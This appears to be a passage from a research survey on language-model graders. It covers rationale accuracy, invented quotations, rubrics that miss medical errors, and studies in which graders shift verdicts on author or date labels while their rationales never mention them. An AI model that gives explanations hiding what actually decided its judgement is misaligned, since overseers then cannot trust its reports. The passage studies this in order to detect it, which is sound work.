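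*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two kinds of reward on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 3 Pro prepared a reference rationale for each pair of responses and checked whether the grader's reasons captured the reference's main points. Each cell gives the accuracy of the verdicts, then the share of *correct* verdicts whose reasons failed this check, both in percent.

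| Grader | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| 8B, verdicts rewarded | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons rewarded | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |
| 14B, before training | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| 14B, verdicts rewarded | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
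| 14B, verdicts and reasons rewarded | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

For the 14B grader, rewarding only verdicts raised accuracy slightly on all three tests but made mismatched reasons considerably more common. For the 8B grader, the share of mismatched reasons hardly changed. Verdict accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the reasons in other trained graders. Two 32B versions of RM-R1 were 73.2% and 75.1% accurate on HelpSteer3, but their reasons failed the check in 50.7% and 32.9% of correct verdicts, respectively.

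These figures measure agreement with Gemini, not whether the rationales are correct. Gemini had the correct verdict when it wrote most of the reference rationales, and a grader that gives a different but valid reason fails the check. Gemini's own reasons failed in only 1.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, as expected given that it wrote the references and did the checking. However, Lai and colleagues validated the checks against human annotators, and the comparison before and after training is more trustworthy than the absolute rates because the same checker assessed both.

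### Rewarding the reasons as well

If verdict rewards leave the rationale unsupervised, training can reward good reasons too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded similarity to human critiques and reports better results than verdict-only training on two small models. Training still has to reward the verdict, though, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the grader gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

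EnGRICH's reward is closer to a rubric. A second model, which has learned from human critiques, writes a checklist of points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points in those three categories, the quality of the critique is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so an incorrect point costs twice as much as a missing one. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The grader receives credit for its critique only if its verdict is also correct.

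Li and colleagues compared several training methods on the same base models, using 12,000 human critiques and another 48,000 pairs that had only preference labels. The figures are accuracies averaged over seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict rewards | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict rewards plus agreement with human critiques (12,000 pairs only) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
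| Verdict rewards plus similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation lowered Qwen's average accuracy and raised Gemma's. The comparison with verdict rewards is a little unfair because imitation could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, but the fourth method used the same pairs and still did better on both models. The similarity reward gave almost no advantage over verdict rewards here, so the earlier success with human critiques may not carry over to other models.

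The tests that removed parts of EnGRICH are more informative about the rationale. Without the reward for critique quality, Gemma's average accuracy fell to about 68.2, and the share of its correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. When Li and colleagues stopped training the checklist writer after its initial round on human critiques, accuracy fell to about 66.7, slightly below the accuracy with plain verdict rewards, so a mediocre checklist may be no better than none. The measure of unreliable critiques again depends on a model, GPT-5.5, which compared Gemma's critiques with human ones.

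### Reasoning inferred from human ratings

Human critiques are expensive, and most collections of graded texts contain only scores. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct the missing reasoning through rejection sampling. They gave a reasoning model the raters' guidelines and a text, had it write 16 separate reasoning traces that each ended in a rating, and kept the first trace whose rating matched the human one.

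The researchers did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot responses. Where they had several ratings per text, they excluded texts on which the raters disagreed strongly. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each task to write the inferred reasoning and the rating. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the ratings alone.

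The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how often two raters put a pair of texts in the same order rather than the opposite order. It's 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for unrelated ratings. The reasoning comes from DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Before training | Reasoning and ratings | Ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.463 | 0.329 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
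| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
| Summary consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.193 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| Translation | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.162 | 0.297 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.191 |

Training with inferred reasoning beat training on ratings alone on seven of the eight tasks. On the eighth, story engagement, agreement with people almost disappeared. Using traces from gpt-oss-120b instead gave nearly the same average (0.280). A higher tau didn't always mean closer scores. On summary consistency, the average squared error rose from 2.90 to 3.48.

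The ratings-only comparison probably exaggerates the value of the reasoning traces. The base model had already learned to reason before answering, so training it to return only a rating also removed that skill. The ratings-only model also seems to have learned all the tasks together, while the others learned one task each. A fairer test would start from a model without built-in reasoning and train it on one task at a time, once with traces and once with only ratings.

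Zhang and colleagues also used the traces to rewrite the guidelines, which helps users who can't retrain a commercial model. A language model turned ten traces per rating level into step-by-step instructions. For the rubric, the model extracted short criticisms from 50 traces per level. The researchers grouped similar criticisms and selected typical examples, which the model used to write new level descriptions.

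With guidelines based on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the average tau for four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 0.316 to 0.361. With guidelines based on gpt-oss-120b's traces, it rose to 0.341. The models also agreed more with one another, as their average intraclass correlation rose from 0.580 to 0.621, although agreement fell on story engagement. Even with the original guidelines, the large models averaged 0.316, compared with 0.281 for the small trained grader, so using a better model may be easier than training one.

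### A matching score doesn't reveal the reasoning

It's tempting to treat these traces as the raters' own thoughts, but the filter checks only the rating. Consider a model that guesses at random on a five-point scale. The chance that at least one of its 16 guesses matches the human rating is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{16} \approx 0.97$$

A reasoning model doesn't guess at random, but the calculation shows that the filter is easy to pass. A rater may have given a story a 2 for its dull characters, while the trace that passes attributes the score to an abrupt ending. Zhang and colleagues, who had no record of the raters' reasoning, acknowledge that a matching trace is more likely, but not guaranteed, to approximate it.

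Another of their tests suggests that the traces can be useful without recovering human reasoning. They gave a model the human rating and asked it to explain how someone could have arrived at it. Guidelines based on these after-the-fact explanations raised tau on chatbot correctness from 0.354 to 0.376, slightly more than guidelines based on the original traces (0.370). On story engagement, they helped less than the guidelines based on the original traces (0.330 compared with 0.380). Much of the benefit may come from spelling out what each score usually means, which a plausible explanation can do even if no rater reasoned that way.

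### When rationales make training worse

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of filter on 18 tasks, including mathematics, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20,000 examples per task, either with rationales or with answers alone.

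Adding rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on the four mathematics tasks, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks overall. Rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks when the researchers changed the base model or had stronger models write the rationales. They tended to help most where training on answers alone gave low accuracy. The researchers' fitted line implies that rationales stop helping once answer-only training reaches about 84% accuracy. This estimate uses a negative slope to match their graph, although the printed formula omits the minus sign.

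None of the tasks is grading, and the base model is old. Still, the pattern fits the earlier suggestion that reasoning helps when it is more reliable than a quick judgment. If a grader trained on labels alone already judges a simple criterion well, its developer has little reason to expect rationales to improve it, though testing both versions is still worthwhile.

### Biases with and without written reasons

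Training on reasons might still be worthwhile if it made a grader harder to fool. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026) with JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. For most of these biases, a model rewrote pairs of responses so that the worse one gained an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as an authoritative citation, and the better one lost it. The bias rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

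Three of the biases, such as position bias, don't apply to graders that score each response separately, so the last column below is a simple average of the other nine.

| Grader | Output | Length | Authority | Formatting | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text, prompted | 11.2 | 3.1 | 22.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text, prompted | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Text, trained to grade | 51.2 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 51.0 |
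| Selene 1 Mini 8B | Text, trained to grade | 23.9 | 21.6 | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Score only | 12.5 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Score only | 38.2 | 6.3 | 35.2 | 24.4 |

Prometheus 2, a successor to the grader that writes feedback strictly by the rubric, reversed 62.5% of its correct verdicts when the worse response cited authorities. A Skywork model, which outputs only a score, reversed 3.5%. Writing reasons doesn't by itself protect a grader from being swayed by such citations. But the models differ in age and training data, and some of the reversals by graders that write text may be ordinary variation between runs.

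The same researchers also trained both kinds of grader from Qwen2.5-7B. Without training against bias, the text-writing version had a bias rate of 20.7%, compared with 33.3% for the score-only version. The text-writing version's lower rate may not come from the reasoning, because its figure covers all 12 biases while the score-only figure covers only nine, and the training methods also differ. After training on examples of the biases, the rates fell to 10.8% for the text-writing version and 12.2% for the score-only version. The score-only version was then slightly more accurate on the altered pairs, at 80.5% compared with 77.4%.

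## Do rationales invent evidence, and does the invention reach the score?

A rationale based on stated criteria can ground a score in the text only if its statements about the text are true. Better agreement with human scores doesn't show that those statements are true. To test whether rationales ground scores in the text, we need to know how often graders make false statements about it and how much those statements change the score.

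### Catching an invented remark

The easiest way to check for invented evidence is to search the student's answer for the words the grader quotes. Suppose a prompt tells two graders to quote the words that earn each point. Both give the leaf answer 3 points out of 3, although the student never names the colours that chlorophyll absorbs.

| | Quotation for "absorbs red and blue light" | Found in the answer? | Supports the point? |
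|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | "It absorbs red and blue light" | No | No |
| Grader B | "soaks up sunlight" | Yes | No |

The search catches grader A, which credited a missing step and made up a quotation for it. Grader B passes because the student wrote the words it quoted, but it misread them, perhaps because sunlight contains red and blue light. A text search can confirm that a quotation exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the point.

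An experimenter can also add a sentence that earns a point, instead of deleting one as suggested earlier. Adding a sentence that names red and blue light should raise a careful grader's score from 2 to 3, but a grader that had already invented that sentence will give a 3 both times. Such tests work even on direct scoring, but they don't reveal what the grader invented. For that, someone has to read the rationale and mark each false statement, which is slow but can catch misread quotations, false paraphrases and invented criteria.

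### Genuine quotations that don't support the point

Nobody seems to have measured how often graders behave like grader B, but a study of medical question answering is a close parallel. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions from four treatment guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program searched for each quotation in the guideline, and a language model decided whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim.

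Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the quotations that fell short still gave partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the fully supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%, so most of its claims were sound and it had quoted too little. A grader could also quote too little, so an inadequate quotation wouldn't prove that the student hadn't earned the point.

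A text search can also wrongly flag quotations as invented. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) checked whether models that draft education plans had quoted parents accurately. On ten transcripts, 95.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched exactly, compared with 46.9% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's figure rose to 59.4% when the check ignored punctuation. The prompt called for the parent's own words but didn't require exact copying, so some of the remaining mismatches may be light rewording. A grading prompt should therefore require exact copying, and the check should ignore trivial differences.

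*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a grading system with such a check built in. RULERS turns the rubric into a fixed checklist and makes the grader cite evidence for its decisions. A program then checks the citations against the text. (*Faithful or Fabricated?* describes a similar design that also locks the evidence before scoring.) Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the checklist decisions into a score.

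With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, removing the evidence stage lowered weighted kappa on all four test sets. It fell from 0.708 to 0.683 on school essays, from 0.398 to 0.374 on summaries, from 0.529 to 0.509 on English learners' essays and from 0.614 to 0.561 on short texts generated from data. These drops are about the size of the standard errors, so the evidence stage may have improved agreement with human scores a little or not at all. The comparison didn't count invented quotations, so the check could have removed many of them without bringing the scores closer to human ones.

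### Planting false sentences

In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) measured how scores change as a text contains more unsupported content. Using data from the travel company Expedia, they took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-support conversations and replaced one sentence at a time until all five contained something unfaithful to the conversation.

GPT-4o wrote the replacements. Some contradicted the source, for example by changing a booking charge from 1,078.84 to 899.50 Canadian dollars. Others kept the original fact and added something the source didn't contain, such as a remark that the charge was about the price of a new iPhone 14. Five models then scored each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. In one condition they wrote their reasoning first, and in the other they gave only the score.

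The table shows the average drop in score for each additional altered sentence. If a grader's scores fell steadily from 5 for a faithful summary to 1 for a wholly altered one, each drop would be 0.80. Each cell lists the drop when the grader gives reasons before the score, then the drop when it gives only the score.

| Grader | Contradictions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.54 |
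| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.28 / 0.37 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.16 |

Writing reasons made GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B more sensitive to both kinds of alteration. GPT-4o-mini became more sensitive only to additions, and the two weakest graders became less sensitive to both. When every sentence contradicted the source, Claude 3 Haiku gave an average score of 4.65 with reasons and 3.67 without them.

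Jing and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning keeps a grader responsive to errors, and they dismiss the weak graders' better results without reasoning as unresponsiveness. That is hard to accept, since the score-only versions responded more to the planted errors. The simpler reading is that giving reasons helped the graders that could find the errors and hurt the ones that couldn't.

One of Haiku's rationales was clearly not grounded in the source. According to the source, nobody had changed a reservation, but the altered sentence reported several changes. Haiku wrote that the sentence was accurate and consistent with the source, then gave it a 5. The score follows logically from the false rationale, but we can't conclude that the rationale caused it, because Haiku was also far too lenient when it wrote no rationale.

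Graders also invented criteria. Llama-3.1-8B gave an accurate property description the lowest score because the description left out kitchen details such as the stove. The rubric covered whether the source supported what the description contained, not whether the description was complete. When GPT-4 scored 1,393 unaltered sentences individually, it gave 6.8% of them a score of 1, mostly because a single sentence gave incomplete information.

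The graders are long out of date, and 51 summaries is a small sample. The difference between contradictions and additions also depends partly on the rubric, which treated harmless unverifiable details leniently. But the design is still good because it tests the scores directly and can compare graders whether or not they write reasons.

### How often are the reasons false?

Direct counts of false statements in grading rationales are few, and no published experiment seems to trace such statements through to the score. Two quantities matter. If a false remark can only raise the score, the average undeserved credit is

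$$p(\text{false remark}) \times \big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{false remark}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{no false remark}]\big)$$

In the earlier version of the leaf example, a false remark about red and blue light appeared in 20% of runs, and the expected score was 0.9 points higher in those runs, so the average undeserved credit was $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ points. A grader could invent evidence in half its rationales and cause little scoring error if the inventions barely affected the score. The calculation also assumes that the false remark raised the score. If the grader was already likely to score the answer too high, it might have given the 3 anyway.

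Published studies mostly cover how often rationales invent evidence, and often for explanations that came without a score. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites an earlier study by Balse and colleagues, in which 15 of 30 model-written explanations of errors in students' programs contained at least one incorrect statement and 10 missed at least one error. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) notes that fluent comments on student writing often include content with no basis in the student's work, but doesn't give a rate.

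*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) is closer to grading. Models marked errors or propaganda techniques in texts and explained each mark, and the researchers checked 216 annotations without knowing who had made them. Some explanations appealed to facts "missing" from the text, and others treated subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. The researchers judged only 45.3% of 108 human annotations correct, about the same as for the models, so a human annotator wouldn't necessarily have avoided these mistakes.

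The audits of unsupported verdicts described at the start examined actual grading, but only in disputed or suspicious cases. For essay scores, Do and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their small model's rationales with those of its larger teacher on 1,000 samples, and GPT-4o judged the small model's rationale at least as accurate in 66.7% of them. This is a relative measure from another model, and two equally accurate rationales can both contain false statements. Consistency between critique and verdict doesn't establish that a rationale is accurate either, since a false reason can fit an undeserved score.

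Human checkers also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the people who reviewed its suggestions found inconsistencies in 128 summaries, about a quarter. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), first-pass annotators of medical texts missed both major and minor errors that later reviewers confirmed. A single person reading rationales will therefore probably undercount the inventions. A model can help by suggesting possible inventions, as long as people make the final decision.

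### Human reasons as a yardstick

A possibly quicker check is to compare a model's rationale with one from a trained human rater. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) did this with 30 emails written by American college students of Chinese. Seven models and a certified rater each scored every email from 0 to 6 and explained the score.

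The researchers converted each rationale into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of the human and model rationales. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table compares this similarity with the models' weighted kappa against the same rater.

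| Model | Kappa for scores | Similarity, same score | Similarity, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.0 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o agreed best with the rater's scores but gave quite different reasons. OpenAI o1 gave the most similar reasons but agreed much less on the scores. Six of the seven models also gave reasons more similar to the rater's when the scores differed by a point than when they matched, though Gemini 2.0's figure for one-point differences comes from a single email. Hua and colleagues write in their discussion that similarity was consistently higher when scores matched, but their tables contradict this.

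The differences are small, and the measure has a serious limitation. Before comparing the rationales, the researchers removed all non-English characters, including any Chinese words quoted from a student's email, and common function words on a standard list that includes "not". A rationale that invented a quotation or reversed the rater's opinion could therefore still look very similar. The study is reasonable evidence that a matching score doesn't imply matching reasons, but it can't show which reasons were true.

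### Can false reasoning persuade a grader?

Studying graders that read another model's reasoning provides some indirect evidence that false reasoning can affect a verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked graders whether answers to factual questions were correct, with and without showing them the reasoning of the model that had answered. The graders wrote no reasoning of their own.

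Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of one set of 500 questions correctly. When it graded the answers without seeing the reasoning, it accepted about half of the wrong ones. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted 86% of them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing the reasoning reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 29% to 8%, although it also rejected more correct answers. Fluent reasoning can therefore lead a weak grader to accept a wrong answer. A false rationale that the grader wrote itself may do so just as easily, which would fit Haiku's results, but this experiment didn't test that.

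### Errors that no criterion names

A grader can also give a misleading score without making any false statements. Suppose the student adds to the leaf answer that chlorophyll also makes blood red. None of the three criteria mentions blood, so a careful grader quotes the same words as before and awards the same two points. Both links hold, and the rating isn't hallucinated, because it rests on the text and the rubric. But the score will mislead anyone who takes it as a sign that the answer is accurate.

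Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens in medicine. They first used 490 pairs of answers from MedHallu, in which each question has one correct answer and one that contains a hallucination. Three graders scored the answers with three kinds of rubric: a generic one, one with fairly general criteria written for each question, and one with highly specific criteria that named expected facts.

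The measure of success, paired AUROC, gives a rubric full credit when the correct answer scores higher and half credit for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[S_i^{+} > S_i^{-}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[S_i^{+} = S_i^{-}]\Big)$$

$S_i^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer in pair $i$, and $S_i^{-}$ is the score of the hallucinated one. A rubric that doesn't distinguish between them gets 0.5.

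With the generic rubric, the result depended heavily on the grader. The gap between graders narrowed as the rubrics became more specific, because a specific criterion states the fact the grader would otherwise have to know. In the most specific rubrics, 79% of the criteria were about particular facts, and these were twice as likely as the others to distinguish the correct answer from the hallucinated one. A hallucinated answer can be as relevant and complete as a correct one, so criteria about those qualities rarely tell them apart.

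Removing the fact-checking criteria reduced AUROC on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. We calculate from these figures that the correct answer scored higher in about 77% of pairs before the removal and 47% after, while the hallucinated answer scored higher in about 19% before and 14% after. AUROC therefore fell because there were more ties, not because the hallucinated answer scored higher more often. Even the full rubrics missed many errors, although the model that wrote them had background information about the correct answers.

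The main experiment used HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, three medical benchmarks with their own rubrics. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

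Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. AUROC was highest on HealthBench, which averages 11 criteria per question, but reached only 0.599. It was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which averages about two. Under the HealthBench rubrics, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least, although the reviewers agreed that these could affect treatment. A rubric's author can anticipate an answer that understates an emergency, but can hardly list every wrong number an answer might contain.

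Ties were still the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs, so changing the grader didn't solve the problem. Planted errors may differ from natural ones, and nobody had verified that o3's original answers were error-free. But since the two answers in a pair differ only in the planted error, a tie is fairly strong evidence that the rubric didn't register the error.

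Rubric authors can add criteria that penalise known mistakes. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) did this in *HelpBench*, a test of advice on digital privacy and security, but they acknowledge that such criteria can't cover every misconception. Their model-based grader's scores on the factual criteria correlated at 0.96 with the experts' scores. However, the experts were applying the same rubrics, so they and the grader could agree perfectly and still miss an error that a rubric left out.

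When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, the grader detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But the criterion for fabricated evidence also led the grader to hallucinate, often flagging real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

The other remedy was to split each answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, it picked out the planted error as a separate claim 88.7% of the time. It found no support for 87.5% of those errors, so it caught about 78% of all the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, so we can't tell how many were false alarms without a separate check.

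## Do rationales state what actually decided the score?

A rationale can describe the graded text accurately and still leave out what decided the score. Suppose two stories are about equally good, one with a vivid setting and the other with a better plot. A grader that favours human authors may praise the setting when the first story is labelled "human", and the plot when the second one is. Both rationales are true, and a reader who sees only one has no reason to suspect the label. Researchers detect the label's influence by running the grader twice on the same texts and changing only the label.

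### Measuring the shift

The label in such an experiment is a cue, meaning information shown to the grader that isn't evidence of quality. The experimenter attaches label $a$ to the first text and label $b$ to the second, records the verdict, and then swaps the labels. The verdict shift rate is

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid a, b) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid b, a)$$

and the cue acknowledgement rate is the share of all rationales that mention the cue.

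In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of everyday explanations from Reddit. When the prompt dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72 pairs. With the dates swapped, it chose the first in 42, a shift of 30 percentage points. None of the rationales mentioned the dates, so the acknowledgement rate was zero.

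The paper defines the shift as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but it calculates the difference between the two rates, which can be smaller. If 35 verdicts moved towards the newer date and 5 moved away from it, 40 would have flipped but the difference would be 30.

In this example, at least 30 pairs also got a different verdict after the swap. For each of those pairs, the verdict without date labels can match only one of the two labelled verdicts, so the labels must have changed the other. At least 30 of the 200 rationales, or 15%, would therefore have to mention the dates to be complete.

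### Large shifts, few admissions

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six graders and six kinds of label: the author's type (such as human or language model), age, gender, ethnicity and education, and the date of writing. They used 100 pairs from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table shows some results for the stories. Each cell gives the shift towards the first-named label in percentage points, then the acknowledgement rate in percent.

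| Grader | New or old | Human or language model | Educated or uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points depending on the date, but it never mentioned the date. Qwen mentioned the author's education in 13% of its rationales, but by the same reasoning, education must have made the difference in at least 37% of cases.

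Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date more often on the factual answers in ELI5, in 46% and 57% of their rationales respectively. Their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't stop it from having an effect. The other four graders never mentioned the date.

The gender label moved the verdicts by 6 points at most, and no rationale mentioned it. The ethnicity label also had little effect, but Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its ELI5 rationales. Whether a rationale mentions a label is therefore poor evidence of whether the label influenced the verdict. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions the prompt changes that altered the decision and omits those that didn't.

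Some of these labels are at least partly relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a careful grader could have a reason to prefer a newer one. That reason is weaker for stories, but in either case the rationale should mention the date.

A bigger limitation is that both studies asked for the choice before the reason. They are good evidence that an explanation written after the verdict can hide a bias, but they don't test whether reasoning first would have prevented it. The studies also aren't fully independent, since they share a design and a lead author, and GPT-4o's shifts for the date are identical in both.

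### Why an audit of the rationales would miss it

Claude 3 Haiku's rationales discuss the stories, and many of their remarks may be true. An auditor can detect the bias only by comparing verdicts across labels, not by reading the rationales one at a time. Checking quotations doesn't help, because a grader can pick genuine quotations to support whichever story the label favours.

Swapping labels can only reveal the influence of labels the experimenter thought to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for "unverbalized biases", its term for influences that never appear in a model's reasoning. The search needs no access to the model's internals.

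The graders in these two studies are old, but newer ones are also sensitive to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with high reasoning effort where the model allowed it. The models scored sets of 20 story ingredients, such as one-sentence descriptions of a character or an event, from 1 to 7 on four defined criteria. The sentences were ready-made, so differences in writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them.

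Describing a set as the grader's own selection, instead of another model's, raised its score by an average of 0.43 points. All ten graders gave higher scores with this label, and it made no difference which model had really chosen the set. In a second test on research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. So neither built-in reasoning nor a rubric reliably prevents labels from affecting a grader's scores. Chae and colleagues didn't measure whether the written justifications mentioned the labels.

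We have less evidence about whether rationales mention what influenced the score when the grader does reason first. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told graders what would happen to the model they were judging, for example that low scores would lead to retraining. A small DeepSeek-R1 model became slightly more lenient on average, and a keyword search found no mention of these consequences in 4,560 of its reasoning traces. But the search may have been faulty, because its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it's hard to believe that none of them appeared in thousands of traces, many about harmful requests.

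### Criteria, locked notes and misleading labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested whether a more structured procedure makes graders less sensitive to cues. It used 1,000 summaries of documents on subjects from business to mathematics. In most of the experiments, the grader compared two paraphrases by the same language model, so there was usually little to choose between them. The graders were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they judged the pairs under five conditions:

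- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: labels that identify one summary as a language model's and the other as the work of a traditional program, which extracts sentences from the document. For two paraphrases by one model, these labels are true in name only.
- *Flip*: the same labels, swapped.
- *Placebo*: credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- *Reveal-after*: a verdict with the swapped labels, then a chance to revise it after seeing the true ones.

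The experiment compared three protocols. With a free verdict, the grader picked the better summary, or declared a tie, and explained its choice in two to four sentences. Criterion-guided reasoning added an instruction to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, has four steps:

1. The grader writes notes on each summary for each of the four criteria, and quotes or cites the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet.
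2. The notes are locked, so the grader can't revise them to suit a later decision.
3. Using only the notes, the grader gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
4. The scores are added up and the summary with the higher total ranks first. The grader justifies the result in one sentence that refers to the notes.

If $s_{i,k}$ is the score of summary $i$ on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the total is

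$$T_i = \sum_k w_k\, s_{i,k}$$

with equal weights by default.

The table shows results averaged over the five graders. Each cell gives the percentages of verdicts for the first summary, the second summary and a tie.

| Labels | Free verdict | Criterion-guided | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 / 49 / 0 | 14 / 9 / 76 | 5 / 5 / 89 |
| True | 92 / 8 / 0 | 79 / 7 / 14 | 6 / 5 / 89 |
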